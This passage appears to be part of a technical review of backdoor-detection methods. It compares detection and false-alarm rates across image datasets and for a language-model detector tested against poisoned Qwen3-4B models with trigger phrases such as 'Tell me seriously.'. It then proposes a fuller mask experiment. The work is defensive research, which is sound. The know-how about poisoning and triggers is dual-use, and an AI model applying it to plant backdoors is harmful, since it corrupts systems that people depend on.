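BTI-DBF names as the target the class that the model predicts most often on the altered images, so it names a target even for a clean model. To include it in the comparison, Yang and colleagues added a threshold on that class's share of the predictions. In the lenient version, the share must exceed $1/K$ for a model with $K$ classes. In the strict version, the model must assign all the altered images to one class.

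The lenient rule flags almost everything, because the largest share is $1/K$ only if the predictions are spread exactly evenly. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, it flagged every clean model. Oddly, 68% of the trials on clean models passed on TinyImageNet. Perhaps the generator changed almost nothing and the models classified images from their own training set perfectly, which would give an exactly even split.

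The next table gives the average percentage of backdoors detected with the correct target class identified, and the percentage of clean trials flagged. Yang and colleagues left UNICORN out of the TinyImageNet comparison because it took too long to run.

| Dataset and models | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, lenient | BTI-DBF, strict | MMBD, no mask | MMBD-CSO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8 all-to-one attacks | 53.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 72.0 | 84.5 |
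| CIFAR-10, 11 one-to-one attacks | 41.6 | 67.6 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean models flagged | 48 | 100 | 60 | 14 | 4 |
| GTSRB, 8 all-to-one attacks | 35.0 | 32.0 | 19.5 | 64.0 | 82.5 |
| GTSRB, 8 seven-to-one attacks | 66.8 | 68.8 | 55.8 | 46.0 | 78.8 |
| GTSRB, clean models flagged | 54 | 100 | 100 | 24 | 14 |
| TinyImageNet, 7 all-to-one attacks | – | 47.4 | 30.6 | 68.6 | 82.0 |
| TinyImageNet, 8 seven-to-one attacks | – | 59.3 | 27.8 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
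| TinyImageNet, clean models flagged | – | 32 | 18 | 22 | 12 |

MMBD-CSO has the highest average in every group of attacks and the fewest false alarms on every dataset. MMBD-CSO and UNICORN each used ten clean images per class, while BTI-DBF used 250 per class on CIFAR-10, 60 on GTSRB and 25 on TinyImageNet.

However, the all-to-one results are weak evidence for class-dependent masks. MMBD has no mask and uses no clean images, yet it beats UNICORN and both versions of BTI-DBF in all three groups of all-to-one attacks, leading the best of them by 16 to 29 points. Most of MMBD-CSO's advantage in these groups must therefore come from the margin statistic.

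The attacks with one or seven source classes are more informative. On these attacks, plain MMBD finds fewer backdoors than UNICORN or the lenient BTI-DBF, but with the penalty added it finds more than either. This fits the ablation, in which the class masks mattered most for the mixed-label patch. On the one-to-one attacks, however, MMBD-CSO identified the correct target only slightly more often than BTI-DBF, whose mask is truly global (70.0% against 67.6%). They differed much more in false alarms, but those depend heavily on a rule that was not part of BTI-DBF as originally proposed.

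BTI-DBF also identified the correct target in 60% of trials on the mixed-label patch, while MMBD-CSO with a global mask did so in 36%. These figures don't show which method is better, because BTI-DBF flagged every clean model as backdoored and MMBD-CSO flagged hardly any. But they suggest that a global mask can be useful against such an attack, depending on how the rest of the method uses it.

Class masks don't always outperform the older methods either. The CSO versions of Neural Cleanse and PT-RED found fewer backdoors than the lenient BTI-DBF on the one-to-one attacks on CIFAR-10, and fewer than both BTI-DBF and UNICORN on the seven-to-one attacks on GTSRB. Both CSO versions had fewer false alarms than BTI-DBF and UNICORN.

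### Where the older methods score higher

UNICORN beats MMBD-CSO in 4 of 35 individual comparisons. The lenient BTI-DBF beats MMBD-CSO in 7 of 50, and the strict BTI-DBF beats it twice. The table lists all the cases for UNICORN and the lenient BTI-DBF.

| Dataset and attack | Older method | Its detection rate (%) | MMBD-CSO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, all-to-one Bpp | UNICORN | 40 | 36 |
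| CIFAR-10, one-to-one Bpp | UNICORN | 54 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one Bpp | BTI-DBF | 46 | 36 |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one input-aware | BTI-DBF | 60 | 48 |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one WaNet | BTI-DBF | 24 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, one-to-one chessboard | BTI-DBF | 86 | 78 |
| GTSRB, all-to-one input-aware | UNICORN | 42 | 36 |
| GTSRB, seven-to-one patch | UNICORN | 98 | 92 |
| GTSRB, seven-to-one mixed-label patch | BTI-DBF | 74 | 58 |
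| TinyImageNet, all-to-one chessboard | BTI-DBF | 86 | 48 |
| TinyImageNet, seven-to-one chessboard | BTI-DBF | 86 | 68 |

Several of these differences amount to only two or three trials, and a method that flags half or all of the clean models can more easily detect backdoored ones. The difference for the chessboard trigger on TinyImageNet is harder to dismiss, because BTI-DBF detects 38 percentage points more of the all-to-one backdoors than MMBD-CSO and passes 68% of the clean trials. Five of the eleven cases involve Bpp or input-aware triggers. In the overlap measurements on CIFAR-10, these were the two triggers that gave images features resembling those of the target class, so the five cases may reflect a real weakness of the CSO penalty rather than noise.

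### The effect of low poisoning rates

Yang and colleagues point out that UNICORN detected 95% of patch backdoors at a poisoning rate of 5% in its original tests, but only 54% at 0.1% in theirs. They give corresponding figures of 100% and 72% for BTI-DBF. The 100% wasn't a detection rate in the same sense, because BTI-DBF's designers measured it only on backdoored models.

Testing at a low rate is fair, since an attacker can choose one. But the paper has no results for UNICORN or BTI-DBF at higher rates, so it isn't clear how much of their disadvantage would remain.

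The false alarm results also conflict. With the strict rule, BTI-DBF flagged 60% of clean trials on CIFAR-10 and 100% on GTSRB. In the BAN experiments, it flagged none of 20 clean ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. The two teams trained their own models and may have used different rules for flagging a model. Until someone explains the difference, BTI-DBF's false alarm rate is weak evidence about global masks.

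Nobody seems to have compared CSO with FeatureRE on the same models. DBD couldn't be included in such a comparison because it doesn't evaluate finished models.

### What a fuller test would need

No 2026 paper appears to have repeated the mask comparison. Li and colleagues came closest with their language-model version of CSO, for which they compared two penalties, both without a learned mask. The penalty they adopted, described above, uses the direction from the original text towards genuine texts of the target class. The alternative uses the activations of those genuine texts as the direction.

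This change of reference point made a large difference. On the seven-topic task with Qwen3-4B and the trigger phrase "Tell me seriously.", the word-by-word search with the alternative penalty found 3 of 10 backdoors whether the attacker mislabelled the poisoned texts or labelled them correctly. It also flagged 5 of 10 clean models. With the adopted penalty, the search missed at most one backdoor per attack and flagged one clean model. The alternative did nearly as well for the rare-token trigger "mb". Even without a mask, then, how a penalty measures resemblance to a class can matter a great deal, at least in text.

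A proper test of the masks would keep the detector and the penalty fixed and change only the mask. It would need four versions:

- no mask, with every weight set to 1;
- one global mask;
- one global mask with a size penalty like BAN's;
- a separate mask for each class.

If the version without a mask did as well as the class masks, the clean images of each class would explain the class masks' performance. If the size penalty made global masks do as well as class masks, the problem with global masks would be that they keep too many features, which can be fixed without a separate mask for each class.

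The test should include GTSRB, because a mask shared by 43 classes is more likely to keep every activation than one shared by ten. If Yang and colleagues are right, class masks should have a larger advantage there. The test should also cover several poisoning rates for each attack and at least one other detector. Neural Cleanse would be a good choice because it uses clean images with or without the penalty.

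Each kind of mask would need its own $\lambda$, which the defender could choose using Li and colleagues' method, without knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender copies the suspicious model, fine-tunes some copies on clean samples, and plants a known backdoor in others. The defender then picks the $\lambda$ that finds the most planted backdoors while flagging fewer than 10% of the copies without one.

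Testing more models would help more than repeating runs on the same ones. If each kind of mask were tested on its own set of models, with one run per model, about 180 models per mask would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 88% and 96%. About 30 would be enough for a difference between 36% and 70%. These estimates use the usual formula for comparing two proportions, and testing every mask on the same models would probably reduce them. Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored models for each of 50 combinations of dataset and attack, and running the four versions on those 500 models would require no new attacks.
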